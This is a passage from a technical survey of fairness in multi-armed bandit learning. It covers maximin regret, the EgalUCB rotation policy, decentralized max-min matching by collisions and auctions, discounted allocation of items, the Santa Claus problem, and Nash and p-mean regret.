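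The planner must therefore keep a running total for each user. Harada and colleagues point out that the standard theory of combinatorial bandits, in which the planner chooses a set of assignments in each round, does not cover this case because it assumes that the objective is a sum over rounds and that the benchmark repeats one choice. Their algorithm uses the running totals to give less weight to users who have already received a lot.

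A planner using the minimum of expectations has less need to react to luck. Suppose two users alternate between the same two cloud machines, but by chance A's jobs fall in busier hours. Their expected waits are equal, so the planner can leave the timetable alone. A planner using the expectation of the minimum would give A the faster machine until A had caught up. This correction can matter after 100 rounds, but the lemma implies that for a fixed timetable its benefit per round shrinks towards zero as the run lengthens.

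## Learning when every user values the arms alike

When each arm is worth the same to every user, the planner can equalise users' expected rewards by rotating the arms among them, and only has to learn which arms to rotate. Lim and colleagues study this case in their cloud-machine model, in which the planner gives each of n users a separate arm in every round, choosing from k > n arms.

### The best an informed planner can do

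Number the arms from best to worst, so that μ₁ is the highest mean and μₙ the nth highest. Even a planner who knows all the means cannot give the worst-off user more than

(T/n) · (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ).

The n users hold different arms in each round, so their expected rewards add up to at most the sum of the n best means. Over T rounds, the total is at most T times that sum. The worst-off user's expected reward can't exceed the average, so it is at most T/n times the sum. Rotating the n best arms among the users reaches this limit, because each user then holds each of these arms once every n rounds.

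Suppose there are two users and four arms with means of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2:

| Policy | A, per round | B, per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the 0.9 arm, B keeps the 0.7 arm | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| A and B take turns with these two arms | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| A and B take turns with the 0.9 and 0.4 arms | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.3 |

Only the second policy reaches the limit of 0.8 per round. Under the first policy, maximin regret grows by 0.1 per round, although the planner is using the right arms. Under the third, it grows by 0.15 per round because one of the arms the planner is using is wrong.

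### EgalUCB

The policy that Lim and colleagues propose, EgalUCB, divides the run into blocks of n rounds and works as follows:

1. Give every untried arm an infinite score, so that the planner tries each arm early on.
2. At the start of a block, pick the n arms with the highest scores.
3. Rotate these arms among the users for n rounds, so that each user has each arm once.
4. Set each arm's score to its average reward so far plus a margin of √(6 ln t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N the number of times the planner has assigned the arm to anyone. Return to step 2.

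The margin is √3 times as wide as in standard UCB because EgalUCB allows noisier rewards. Rewards can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but large deviations from the mean must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

The short version of the published pseudocode updates only the arms used in the last block, while the detailed version updates every arm. The detailed version is the one to follow, because if a good arm happens to give low rewards early on, its score has to rise while it is unused, or the planner may never choose it again.

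In the example with four arms, suppose every observed average equals the true mean. After 1,000 rounds, the planner has used the 0.9 arm almost every time, the 0.7 arm about 775 times, the 0.4 arm 147 times and the 0.2 arm 78 times. The scores of the last three arms are all about 0.93, because the poorer arms have wider margins. Using the two poorest arms has reduced the total reward by about 83, or a little under 42 for each user, out of the 800 each could have had.

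### One learning problem under both objectives

The cost to each user in this example is exactly half the total cost, and the same holds for any number of users. Suppose the planner picks arms for a block whose means add up to 0.3 less than those of the n best. Each user has every arm once, so each user loses 0.3 over the block. The total falls by 0.3 in each of the n rounds, or by 0.3 × n. Adding up the blocks gives

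maximin regret = total regret / n.

The same arms are therefore best under both objectives, and a planner that learns quickly for one also learns quickly for the other. Rotation does not reduce the total reward, because it changes only who holds each arm. The blocks reduce it slightly, since a planner that reconsiders its choice only every n rounds may use a poor arm up to n times more than necessary.

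The lowest maximin regret that any policy can guarantee is the lowest total regret that any policy can guarantee, divided by n. Maximin regret is always at least total regret divided by n, because the worst-off user's expected reward is at most the average. The two are equal when every user has the same expected reward, and a planner can ensure this by taking any method for choosing n arms out of k and assigning the chosen arms to the users at random in each round. Researchers have studied the total-reward version since the 1980s as the bandit problem with multiple plays, and their results apply here.

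The argument also holds when users can share arms. Lim and colleagues consider arms that can each serve up to C users at once, all of whom receive the same reward. If the users form fixed teams of C, each team acts like a single user, and the planner rotates the n/C best arms among the teams. Everyone gets better arms on average, but the planner sees only n/C rewards per round instead of n.

### The guarantees and their proofs

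Lim and colleagues prove two upper bounds on EgalUCB's maximin regret. The first depends on the gap Δ between the nth and the (n+1)th best means, and on D, the loss per round from using the n worst arms instead of the n best:

R(T) ≤ 2136 (k − n) ln T / Δ + 4kD/n.

The second holds for any means between 0 and 1:

R(T) ≤ √(8544 (k − n) T ln T / n) + 4k · min(n, k − n) / n.

Both bounds are zero when k = n, as they should be, because every arm is then always in use and there is nothing to choose.

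The proof of the first bound has three parts:

1. In nearly every block, each arm's average is within its margin of the true mean. The chance of an exception in block b is at most 2k/(b²n³), so exceptions add only a constant to the regret.
2. If there is no exception and the planner still picks a wrong set of arms, the set's shortfall is at most twice the sum of the margins of the arms that should not be in it. At least some of those arms must therefore have wide margins, which means that the planner has rarely tried them.
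3. Each use of an arm narrows its margin, so this can happen only a limited number of times. To count them, the proof sorts the blocks by how many of the wrong arms the planner has rarely tried. This technique comes from *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2014).

The second bound follows from the first by treating small and large shortfalls separately. Each user loses less than δ in each block where the shortfall is below some threshold δ, and there are only T/n blocks, so these losses total less than δT/n per user. Losses in the other blocks total at most about 2136 (k − n) ln T / δ. Choosing δ to make the two totals equal gives the square root.

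There is also a lower bound that applies to every policy. If k is at least 2n, then for any policy there is a set of arms, with normally distributed rewards and means between 0 and 1, for which

R(T) ≥ √((k − n)T) / (76n).

The proof compares two sets of arms that are hard to tell apart. In the first set, n arms have a small mean d and the other k − n have a mean of 0. The planner makes nT assignments, so some n of the arms with mean 0 receive at most n²T/(k − n) assignments in total. The second set is the same except that these n arms have a mean of 2d, which makes them the best. If d is √((k − n)/(8T)) / n, the planner cannot reliably detect the difference from so few trials. It therefore behaves in much the same way in both cases, and in at least one of them it often uses the wrong arms.

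With 10 arms, five users and 150,000 rounds, the second upper bound is about 124,000 and the lower bound is about 2.3. If the ten means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an informed planner collects about 109,000 for each user, so even a planner who collected nothing would satisfy the upper bound. With twice as many arms as users, the upper bound falls below 0.1 per round only after about 14 million rounds.

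The constants are therefore useless for predicting how much a user will lose, but the bound shows that the loss per round approaches zero, roughly as 1/√T.

### Simulations, machine traces and film ratings

In practice EgalUCB does much better than its guarantee. Lim and colleagues' experiments mostly test how its regret changes with T and n. The first set used 10 arms, one to five users and 150,000 rounds. They drew the arms' means at random between 0.01 and 0.99 and repeated each setting 30 times, with rewards that were either normally distributed or 0 or 1. Regret grew more slowly than T and was lower with more users. In another experiment, with 20 arms and 126,000 rounds, regret fell to exactly zero as the number of users rose to 20.

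The second set used real data from Google's published records of jobs on its computing clusters. Lim and colleagues took the 100 machines with the most entries among the first 4 million. The reward was minus the processor cycles per instruction, so faster processing scored higher. With 5 to 25 users, regret again grew at a rate consistent with the second upper bound.

The simulation provides only limited evidence about real machines. In each round it drew a random entry from the machine's whole record, which removed any daily pattern in the load. Cycles per instruction also depend on the program being run, so a machine could score badly because of the programs other customers ran on it.

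Daily patterns in rewards could matter a great deal. In *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously*, Zimmert, Luo and Wei (2019) simulated a planner choosing five arms out of ten to maximise the total reward over ten million rounds. In one simulation, all the arms became much better or much worse together from one phase to the next, while the gap between good and poor arms stayed the same. The regret of a UCB method for choosing sets of arms grew almost in proportion to T. EgalUCB probably has the same weakness, because it also averages rewards from good and bad periods together. The method Zimmert and colleagues propose has regret of order √T even if the rewards follow no fixed distribution, and of order log T if they do. A maximin planner could use this method to choose the arms, then assign them to users at random.

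The last experiment treated 500 films from the MovieLens database as arms and assigned them to between 10 and 50 new users. Each reward was the rating that a randomly chosen existing viewer had given the film. Regret grew slowly again, but the simulation assumes that everyone has the same expected enjoyment of a given film and can watch it repeatedly without tiring of it. Rotation is optimal because of the first assumption, which is much less plausible for films than for machines.

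These experiments support the predicted growth of regret, but they cannot show that EgalUCB learns faster than other methods for choosing n arms, because Lim and colleagues ran only EgalUCB.

### Does regret fall as 1/n or as 1/√n?

Each user loses less reward during learning when there are more users, because the planner sees more rewards per round and the users share the losses from trying poor arms. When the number of arms is fixed and much larger than the number of users n, the worst-case upper bound on each user's loss falls as 1/√n and the lower bound as 1/n.

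Lim and colleagues tested this with 1,024 arms, 262,144 rounds and n users, for n between 2 and 256. The n best arms had a mean of 0.8 and the others 0.5. Regret fell roughly as 1/n, so they conjectured that their lower bound has the right dependence on n and that a better proof would lower the upper bound by a factor of √n.

The experiment cannot settle this, because it keeps the gap between good and poor arms at 0.3. A worst-case bound must hold for every gap, and the hardest gap depends on n.

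Lattimore, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *TopRank*, prove a lower bound for the total-reward version. If k/n is a whole number of at least 8, and there are at least as many rounds as users and as k/n, then any policy has a total regret of at least √(nkT)/(16√2) for some set of arms. Maximin regret is at least total regret divided by n, so

R(T) ≥ √(kT/n) / (16√2).

This falls only as 1/√n. The means in the proof are all between 0 and 1 and the rewards are either 0 or 1, so EgalUCB's upper bound applies to the same arms. In this range, then, the conjecture is wrong. The upper bound already has the right dependence on n, and it is Lim and colleagues' lower bound that is too low. For the numbers of arms and rounds in their experiment, the two lower bounds are:

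| Users | Lim and colleagues | Lattimore and colleagues, divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 | 512 |
| 128 | 1.6 | 64 |

The higher bound comes from a different choice of hard example. Lattimore and colleagues divide the arms into n groups of k/n, with one arm in each group slightly better than the rest. Finding the best arm in one group is like an ordinary bandit problem with k/n arms, where the regret is about √(kT/n), so the total regret over n groups is about √(nkT). In Lim and colleagues' proof, n arms improve at once, and the planner can pool the evidence from all of them. The improvement therefore has to be smaller to remain hard to detect, and users lose less reward when the planner misses it.

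In Lattimore and colleagues' example, the gaps between the better arms and the rest are tiny. With 1,024 arms and 262,144 rounds, the gap is about 0.011 for two users and 0.0014 for 128. A simulation with a gap of 0.3 is therefore very different from these cases.

### Where the upper bounds are loose

The experiment reveals a weakness in the first upper bound, which is for a fixed gap. Apart from the factor k − n, its main term does not fall as n increases, while the measured regret fell roughly as 1/n.

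In *Matroid Bandits* (2014), Kveton, Wen and colleagues had already proved a better bound for the total-reward version. They study problems in which the planner can improve a set by swapping one arm at a time, and choosing any n arms out of k is the simplest example. For rewards between 0 and 1, their UCB method has a total regret of at most about 16 (k − n) ln T / Δ, plus a constant. Dividing by n gives a maximin regret that falls as 1/n when k is much larger than n, as in the experiment.

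Their approach of counting mistakes arm by arm also works for EgalUCB. Suppose that every poor arm is worse than every good one by the same gap Δ, and that all the averages are within their margins:

1. As with ordinary UCB, the planner uses a poor arm in place of a good one only while Δ is at most two of the poor arm's margins.
2. With a margin of √(6 ln t / N), this is possible only while the planner has used the poor arm at most 24 ln T / Δ² times.
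3. Each block uses the arm n times, so the mistake can occur in at most 24 ln T / (nΔ²) + 1 blocks. Each of these blocks costs every user Δ.

The maximin regret from all k − n poor arms is therefore at most (k − n) · [24 ln T / (nΔ) + Δ], plus a small constant for the rare blocks in which an average falls outside its margin.

The original proof misses this factor of n because it uses a technique designed for harder problems, in which the planner must choose among given combinations of arms, such as the links that make up a route. There, the planner may be unable to replace one bad arm without changing the others. According to Zimmert and colleagues, total regret in such problems can be of order nk log T / Δ, which is n times Kveton and colleagues' bound. When n is well below k, both kinds of problem have total regret of order √(nkT) in the worst case over all gaps, so using the general technique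 does not weaken the second upper bound.

The second bound is loose when there are almost as many users as arms, because at most k − n of the arms in use can be wrong. Including this limit in the arm-by-arm count gives EgalUCB a worst-case regret of order (k − n)√(T ln T)/n. With one more arm than users, as with eight machines and seven users, this is √(T ln T)/n, which is lower than the published rate by a factor of √n. EgalUCB therefore achieves the improvement that Lim and colleagues expected, but in a case their lower bound does not cover, since that bound requires at least twice as many arms as users.

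Ignoring constants, the rates for k at least 8n are:

| | Published upper bound for EgalUCB | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap Δ | (k − n) ln T / Δ | (k − n) ln T / (nΔ) |
| Worst case over all gaps | √((k − n)T ln T / n) | √(kT/n) |

For fixed gaps, *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited* (2015) connects its lower bound to the classic one for multiple plays. No policy that learns well whatever the arms' means can have total regret of lower order than (k − n) log T / Δ.

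The worst-case rates differ only by a factor of √(ln T), about 3.5 after 150,000 rounds. Lim and colleagues conjecture that a policy based on MOSS, a variant of UCB that removes this factor for a single user, would also remove it here. Zimmert and colleagues' method is not based on MOSS, but it already achieves a total regret of order √(nkT) for bounded rewards when n is at most k/2. Assigning the arms to users at random gives each user a regret of order √(kT/n), without the logarithm.

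Later work on choosing several arms is consistent with these rates, although it is not about fairness between users. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (2025) states that the regret of UCB methods per chosen arm grows as √(kT/n), up to logarithms. Under rotation, regret per chosen arm equals maximin regret. For fixed gaps, *Efficient Matroid Bandit Linear Optimization Leveraging Unimodality* (2025) describes a method that also removes an unnecessary constant factor from Kveton and colleagues' bound, but the method takes more computation and works only for rewards between 0 and 1.

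## Learning when users value the arms differently

When every user values the arms alike, rotating the best arms gives the worst-off user an equal share of the largest possible total. When values differ, the arm that would help the worst-off user most may be worth even more to someone else. *My Fair Bandit* (Bistritz, Baharav and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users who each take one of four arms. Arm 2 is worth 0.9 to user D and 0.5 to user B. The total is highest, at 2.15, when D has arm 2 and B has an arm worth 0.25. If B has arm 2 and D takes an arm worth 0.5, all four users get 0.5 and the total falls to 2. A planner that learned to maximise the total would leave the worst-off user 0.25 below the best possible minimum in every round, however accurate its estimates became.

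Learning is also harder. Assignments rarely tie for the highest total, but they commonly tie for the highest minimum, because the minimum depends on one user and the others can often swap arms without changing it. In a second example, with ten users, 136 of the 3,628,800 possible assignments tie for the highest minimum. A central planner can pick any of them, but users who choose their own arms and cannot talk to each other must all settle on the same one.

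### One arm each and no messages

Bistritz and colleagues study users in that position. If two users pick the same arm, they collide and both get nothing, as when two wireless devices transmit on one channel. The users can agree on a procedure in advance, but during the run each sees only its own rewards and collisions. There must be at least as many arms as users, or at least one user would get nothing each round.

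The objective takes the smallest expected reward in each round and adds these up. If ρ* is the highest minimum that any single assignment can reach, then

R(T) = Σₜ [ρ* − the smallest expected reward in round t].

Regret of order log T is unavoidable. If some procedure did better, a single user could run it with n − 1 imaginary users who always get more than the real user could get from any arm. The real user would always be worst off, so maximin regret would be at least as large as that user's ordinary regret, which Lai and Robbins showed must grow like log T.

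### Finding the best minimum with a threshold

Bisection on a threshold τ finds ρ*. For each τ, the search links every user to the arms worth at least τ to them, then checks for a perfect matching, which gives each user a different arm using only these links. A perfect matching exists exactly when some assignment gives everyone at least τ. Bisection works because raising τ can only remove links. The search tests the middle of the range, then continues in the upper half if there is a perfect matching and in the lower half otherwise.

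Here is an example with three users and three arms:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Starting from the range 0 to 1, the first four tests are:

| τ | A's links | B's links | C's links | Perfect matching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 0.75 | 1 | none | 1 | no |
| 0.625 | 1 | none | 1, 2 | no |
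| 0.5625 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | no |

In the last test, every user has an acceptable arm, but A and B both need arm 1. Further tests converge to ρ* = 0.5. Achieving this value requires giving arm 1 to B, while A and C can split the other two arms either way. Giving arm 1 to A allows the highest total, 1.9, but leaves B with 0.3.

A mistaken estimate can change both the assignment and the worst-off user. If the estimate of B's value for arm 3 were 0.55 instead of the true 0.3, the best assignment would appear to be arm 1 for A, arm 3 for B and arm 2 for C. B would then be worst off, with 0.3, whereas under the correct assignment A is worst off, with 0.5. But values far from the threshold τ don't need precise estimates, because a test uses only which side of τ each value is on.

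### Testing a threshold by colliding

A planner who has the whole table can quickly check for a perfect matching, but users who each know only their own row have to check by trial. In Bistritz and colleagues' method, each user picks at random among the arms it estimates to be worth at least τ. Users who do not collide keep their arm, and those who collide draw again. If some users are still colliding when time runs out, they try all the arms in turn, so that everyone experiences a collision and knows the test has failed. If the test succeeds, the users raise τ by a small step. They occasionally restart τ from zero, in case it has passed the highest reachable value.

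Between tests, the users play the best matching they have found recently, and each of these periods is a third longer than the last. The number of tests therefore grows like log T. The users do not know how long a random search needs or how accurate their estimates must be, so the searches and the sampling periods also have to lengthen slowly. This makes regret grow slightly faster than log T, by a factor of log log T in the basic version.

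That rate doesn't show how long a random search can take when there are many users. Leshem's *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) puts the number of states the search can pass through at (2k)ⁿ, or about ten trillion for ten users and ten arms, and describes the method's dependence on n as exponential. The method can be much faster in practice. In Bistritz and colleagues' simulations, the ten users learned a best assignment by the sixth cycle of sampling, searching and playing.

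Leshem replaces the random search with an auction. The users first use collisions to put themselves in order, then test a threshold as follows:

1. Each user sets a private price of 0 on every arm worth at least τ and rules out the rest.
2. The users take turns. A user without an arm moves to its cheapest acceptable one.
3. If another user already holds that arm, the two collide. The previous holder leaves and raises its own price for the arm by 1.
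4. After n²(n − 1) turns, any user still without an arm tries them all, which tells everyone that the test has failed.

In the three-user example with τ = 0.5, if users break ties by taking the lowest-numbered arm, A moves to arm 1, B displaces A, and C displaces B. A then takes arm 2, B takes back arm 1 from C, C displaces A from arm 2, and A settles on arm 3. This takes seven of a possible 18 turns. With τ = 0.5625, A and B would keep displacing each other from arm 1 until the turns ran out.

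With ten users and ten arms, a test takes at most 910 rounds. Leshem's regret bound is of order

n³ · f(log T) · log T,

where f can be a function that grows as slowly as one likes, provided it grows without limit. In a ten-user simulation, median regret after 6 million rounds was about 140,000, compared with about 500,000 reported for a 2021 extension of Bistritz and colleagues' method.

The bound treats the gap Δ between ρ* and the next-best minimum as fixed, and it includes a constant that can be enormous when Δ is small. With f(x) = log₂(x + 1), Δ = 0.1 and rewards of up to 1, this constant is more than a trillion, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for runs of fewer than a trillion rounds. Leshem calls the constant a worst case, and the simulations support this. With eight users and a gap of about 0.03, only about one run in a thousand was still using a wrong assignment in the 24th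 cycle, which starts after roughly 17 million rounds. With larger gaps, the share of runs using a wrong assignment fell this low within a few cycles.

Before Leshem's work, Shi and colleagues had already achieved regret of order exactly log T with polynomial rather than exponential dependence on n. In their method, users send their estimates to a leader by colliding to signal 1 and not colliding to signal 0, and the leader works out the assignment. For Bistritz and colleagues' objective, Shi and colleagues' general bound comes to about (nk/Δ + n²k) log T, ignoring smaller factors. When there are as many arms as users, the second term is n³ log T. Leshem's main advantage over this method is therefore privacy, since no user learns what another user's arms are worth.

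### Repeating one assignment or alternating

Both methods are designed to repeat a single best assignment. In the three-user example, repeating it gives A 0.5 and B 0.6 per round. If instead A has arm 1 and B has arm 3 in one round out of seven, and C always has arm 2, then A and B both average 3.9/7, or about 0.56. C averages no less than this, so alternating raises the worst-off user's average over the whole run by 11 per cent.

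This improvement counts as a loss under the per-round objective. B gets only 0.3 when A has arm 1, so regret rises by 0.2 every seven rounds. If users care about their total reward over the run, a benchmark that can change the assignment from round to round is better.

*A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2020) uses a benchmark of this kind for two players whose rewards depend on both players' actions. It applies leximin to each player's gain over what they could guarantee alone, and can always be reached by mixing at most two joint actions. In one of the paper's games, cooperating every round gives each player 0.8, but they can get about 0.92 each on average by mixing an outcome that gives them 0.1 and 1.8 with one that gives them 1.8 and 0.

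Their method has regret of order T^(2/3), and they prove that no method can do better. They measure each player's shortfall separately, so a small error in the minimum can come with a large loss for the other player. For example, the planner may be unable to tell whether the best available pair of averages is (½ + ε, ½ + ε) or (½, 1). Confusing them changes the minimum by only ε but can reduce the second player's reward by almost ½ per round. If regret counted only the worst-off player's reward, the same mistake would add only ε per round, and a rate of √T might be possible.

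### Several items in every round

Harada and colleagues achieve √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, in their rental problem. The planner assigns m items in each round, and a user may get several of them or none. The benchmark can change its assignment from round to round, and the objective is the smallest total reward any user receives over the whole run.

If μᵢₑ is the mean value of item e to user i, and xᵢₑ is the share of rounds in which i gets e, the benchmark comes from a linear programme:

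maximise P, subject to

- Σₑ μᵢₑxᵢₑ ≥ P for every user i,
- Σᵢ xᵢₑ = 1 for every item e, with no negative shares.

If P* is the solution, no planner can give the worst-off user a total mean value above T·P*. A planner who knows the means can come close by giving user i item e in T·xᵢₑ rounds, rounded down. Each user loses at most one round of each item to rounding, so no user ends up more than m below T·P*.

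A planner who does not know the means can use the following rule:

1. In the first n rounds, give all the items to one user at a time, to get one observation of every value.
2. For each user and item, calculate an upper confidence bound.
3. Multiply it by (1 − ε)^(u/m), where u is the user's running total since step 1 and ε is a small number.
4. Give each item to the user with the highest result, add the upper confidence bounds of the items received to each running total, and return to step 2.

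The discount comes from earlier algorithms for planners who see the values before assigning the items. Because of the exponent, the more a user already has, the more they must value an item to get it.

Suppose a coat is worth 0.9 to A and 0.6 to B, and a watch is worth 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B. To show the effect of the discount alone, let the estimates equal the true means and set ε to ½, which is far larger than the planner would use in practice. The table gives the discounted values for A and then B:

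| Round | Coat | Watch | Coat goes to | Watch goes to | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.30 | A | A | 1.7, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.30 | B | A | 2.5, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.38, 0.49 | 0.34, 0.24 | B | A | 3.3, 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.095, 0.172 | 0.084, 0.086 | B | B | 6.5, 4.5 |

Rounds 4 to 7 go the same way as round 3. By round 8, A is so far ahead that B gets the watch too. After that, B always gets the coat and gets the watch in about two of every eleven rounds, which is the solution of the linear programme. A's lead stays between about 2 and 3, so both users' averages approach P*, which is about 0.65 per round.

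A simpler rule would give each item to whichever user has the lower total so far. That also equalises the totals, but at only 0.59 per round, because A often gets the coat and B often gets the watch. The discounted rule does better because it also accounts for who values each item more.

While the planner is still learning, the running totals are sums of upper confidence bounds rather than actual rewards, so a user who receives many uncertain items is credited with more than they have received. The proof requires showing that this excess stays small.

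### What the rule guarantees

The main argument treats the discount factors as weights:

1. The weights start at 1 each, so they add up to n.
2. The planner's allocation maximises the weighted sum of estimated values. Following the linear programme's shares would give each user at least P* on average, so the planner's weighted sum is at least P* times the sum of the weights.
3. The sum of the weights therefore shrinks by at least a fraction εP*/m in every round.
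4. At the end, the worst-off user's weight cannot exceed the sum. Taking logarithms shows that this user's running total is at least about T·P* − εmT/n − (m ln n)/ε.

A larger ε increases the first loss, which comes from correcting too sharply, and reduces the second, which comes from correcting too late. The two losses are equal when ε = √(n ln n / T), where each is m√(T ln n / n).

Replacing the optimistic estimates with mean values adds a larger loss, of order m√(T ln(mnT)). By the lemma that links users' mean-value totals to their realised totals, moving to actual rewards adds no more than this. Harada and colleagues' headline bound is

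m√T ln T / n + m√(T ln(mnT)),

but it applies only if T is at least about e^(2m/P*). Since P* cannot exceed m/n, this means at least 485 million rounds for ten users. The choice of ε above needs only T ≥ n, and for long runs its bound is of order m√(T ln(mnT)), which is no worse.

Their lower bound is of order m√T / n when there are at least as many items as users. For actual rather than mean rewards, the proof requires thousands of times as many items as users. They describe the remaining gap as logarithmic in T, which is correct for a fixed number of users, but the gap also includes a factor of n.

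A standard argument removes part of this factor when there are many more items than users. Suppose one user values a particular item slightly more than the others do. Finding that user is an ordinary bandit problem with n arms, so the planner can lose on the order of √(nT) on that item, and m√(nT) over all m items. If each user is the best recipient for about the same number of items, the worst-off user's shortfall is at least the average shortfall, m√(T/n). The remaining gap is √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

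Ignoring constants, with ten users, 100 items and a million rounds, the published lower bound is 10,000, the higher lower bound is about 32,000 and the upper bound is about 455,000. If every item were worth nearly 1 to everyone, each user could collect almost 10 million, so even a loss as large as the upper bound would be less than 5 per cent of that.

Harada and colleagues extend the rule to cases where each user can hold only a limited number of items at once. The three-user example is such a case, with a limit of one, and a planner using the extended rule would approach the alternating average of 0.56 rather than 0.5. The extended rule requires solving a matching problem in each round, which a computer can do quickly.

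### Why a single round is harder

Allocating the items only once is much harder, even if the planner knows every value. Computer scientists call this the Santa Claus problem, because Santa must divide presents so that the least fortunate child gets as much as possible. If two children agree on the value of every present, the worse-off child can get half the total value only if the presents divide into two piles of equal value. Deciding whether they do is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

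Approximate solutions are hard to find too. Boehmer and Huang (2026), in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, report that guaranteeing more than half of the best possible minimum is NP-hard. The best fast algorithms guarantee only the best minimum divided by n^ε, where ε can be any fixed positive number. *Lift-and-Project Integrality Gaps for Santa Claus* (2024) reports that their running time grows like n^(O(1/ε)), so a better guarantee takes much longer to compute. The paper contrasts these guarantees with those for the mirror-image problem of dividing jobs among machines so that the busiest finishes as early as possible, where a fast algorithm comes within a factor of 2.

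*Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* (2025) proves that even when some allocation gives every user at least a certain amount, finding an allocation that gives nearly all of them nearly that amount is still NP-hard.

Better guarantees are possible if each present has a fixed value and each child either wants it or does not. Fast algorithms can then find an allocation that comes within a factor of 4 of the best minimum, which is the highest value the worst-off child could receive. Boehmer and Huang prove that a linear programme overestimates this value by a factor of at most 3.4. A computer can therefore estimate the value quickly, but their proof does not give a fast way to find the allocation.

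The difficulty comes from dividing indivisible items into bundles. If each user takes exactly one arm, the threshold test solves even a single round quickly. Repetition helps with bundles because a user can receive an item in some of the rounds instead of receiving part of it. Two children with the same tastes can swap unequal piles every day and receive equal value over an even number of days. In general, the rounding loss of up to m is negligible over thousands of rounds, but over two or three it can be as large as the total reward the worst-off user would receive.

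## Who bears the cost of experimenting: people served early and groups served rarely

A user who appears only once, as most patients in a clinical trial do, has no later rounds to make up for a bad outcome. Early patients receive most of the inferior treatments given while researchers learn which works best, and later patients get most of the benefit of that knowledge.

Suppose each round serves a new person, and let m₁, …, m_T be their expected rewards, averaged over both the random results of earlier rounds and the planner's own random choices. A strict maximin planner maximises the smallest of these. Suppose also that no arm has a negative mean. This is plausible if the arms are drugs that have all passed safety tests, though a drug that helps on average can still harm a particular patient.

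### Strict maximin gives no reason to learn

Suppose one of k arms has a mean reward of μ* and the others have a mean of 0. Before the first round the planner has no evidence, so it picks each arm with some fixed probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one arm has a probability of 1/k or less. If that is the good arm, the first person's expected reward is at most μ*/k. The worst-off person's expected reward cannot be higher than this, however long the run. It falls short of μ* by at least 50 per cent with two arms and at least 99 per cent with 100 arms.

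A planner can reach this limit by picking an arm at random in every round and ignoring the results. Everyone then expects μ*/k. Learning would help later people but would not raise the minimum, so plain maximin gives the planner no reason to learn. A known standard treatment raises the minimum but makes experiments harder to justify. If the standard treatment is worth 0.5 and a new drug might be worth nothing, a planner maximising the guaranteed minimum never tries the new drug.

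This result depends on when the planner calculates each patient's expected reward. If a fixed list of patients drew lots for their places in the queue, and the planner did the calculation before the draw, maximin would mean maximising the total, as with other lotteries held before the run. But patients' places usually depend on when they fall ill, and the first to arrive already knows that nobody has tested the drugs.

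### Nash regret and the cost of one uninformed person

Researchers have therefore replaced the minimum with a power mean of m₁, …, m_T, which also rewards the planner for helping people who are not the worst off. Regret is μ* minus this power mean, so it is an average per round rather than a total over the run.

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with the geometric mean in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, and called the shortfall Nash regret. They take expectations before multiplying. Multiplying realised rewards instead would reduce the whole product to zero if the best drug failed for a single patient.

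Standard UCB can do very badly when scored by the geometric mean of people's expected rewards. In one example, one arm always gives 1 and the other has a mean of (2e)^(−T), which is close to zero. UCB's choices are then almost entirely predictable, so the same people get the bad arm in nearly every run. There are at least ln T of these people, and each has an expected reward of at most e^(−T). Each one divides the geometric mean by at least e, so the score is at most 1/T, even though nearly everyone else gets 1.

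Barman and colleagues solve this by picking arms at random for an initial period of order √(kT) rounds, ignoring logarithms, so that everyone served in this period has an expected reward of at least μ*/k. After that, they use a version of UCB with a narrower margin for arms with low observed averages. A refined version uses the results to determine when to stop picking at random, and has Nash regret of order √(k ln T / T). This is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate for the ordinary average, so at p = 0 protecting the people served early barely slows learning.

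Negative powers are much more demanding. Let q = −p, so that a higher q means more concern for people who expect little. The table shows how much one person who expects μ*/100 adds to regret in a very long run where everyone else gets the best arm:

| Score | Added regret, as a multiple of μ*/T |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 0.99 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 4.6 |
| q = 1 | 99 |
| q = 3 | about 333,000 |

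At q = 3, this one person lowers the score of a million-round run by about a fifth.

For any fixed q, regret can approach zero as the run gets longer, but the length needed rises quickly with q. The power mean is at most T^(1/q) times the first person's expected reward, so with two arms and a million rounds, no planner can guarantee more than 71 per cent of μ* at q = 40. Krishna, John and colleagues (2025), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, note that vanishing regret is impossible even with two arms once q reaches T ln T, but in a run of fixed length, substantial worst-case regret is unavoidable at far smaller values of q.

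### Exploring at random, then using UCB

Krishna and colleagues extended Nash regret to the family of power means. Their example is a government programme that installs one of several kinds of solar panel on a new house each round. Their method, Explore-then-UCB, picks arms at random for a fixed period and then switches to standard UCB. For q above 1, its regret is at most of order √k / T^(1/(4q)). At q = 3, reducing this bound by a factor of ten takes a trillion times as many rounds.

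Their proof for p ≤ 0 also requires every arm to have a mean of at least 32√(k ln T √(ln k)) / T^(1/4). They argue that for very long runs this only requires the means to be positive. But with two arms and rewards of at most 1, no arm can meet the condition unless the run exceeds a billion rounds. The condition also excludes arms that give no reward, which make it hard to protect people served early.

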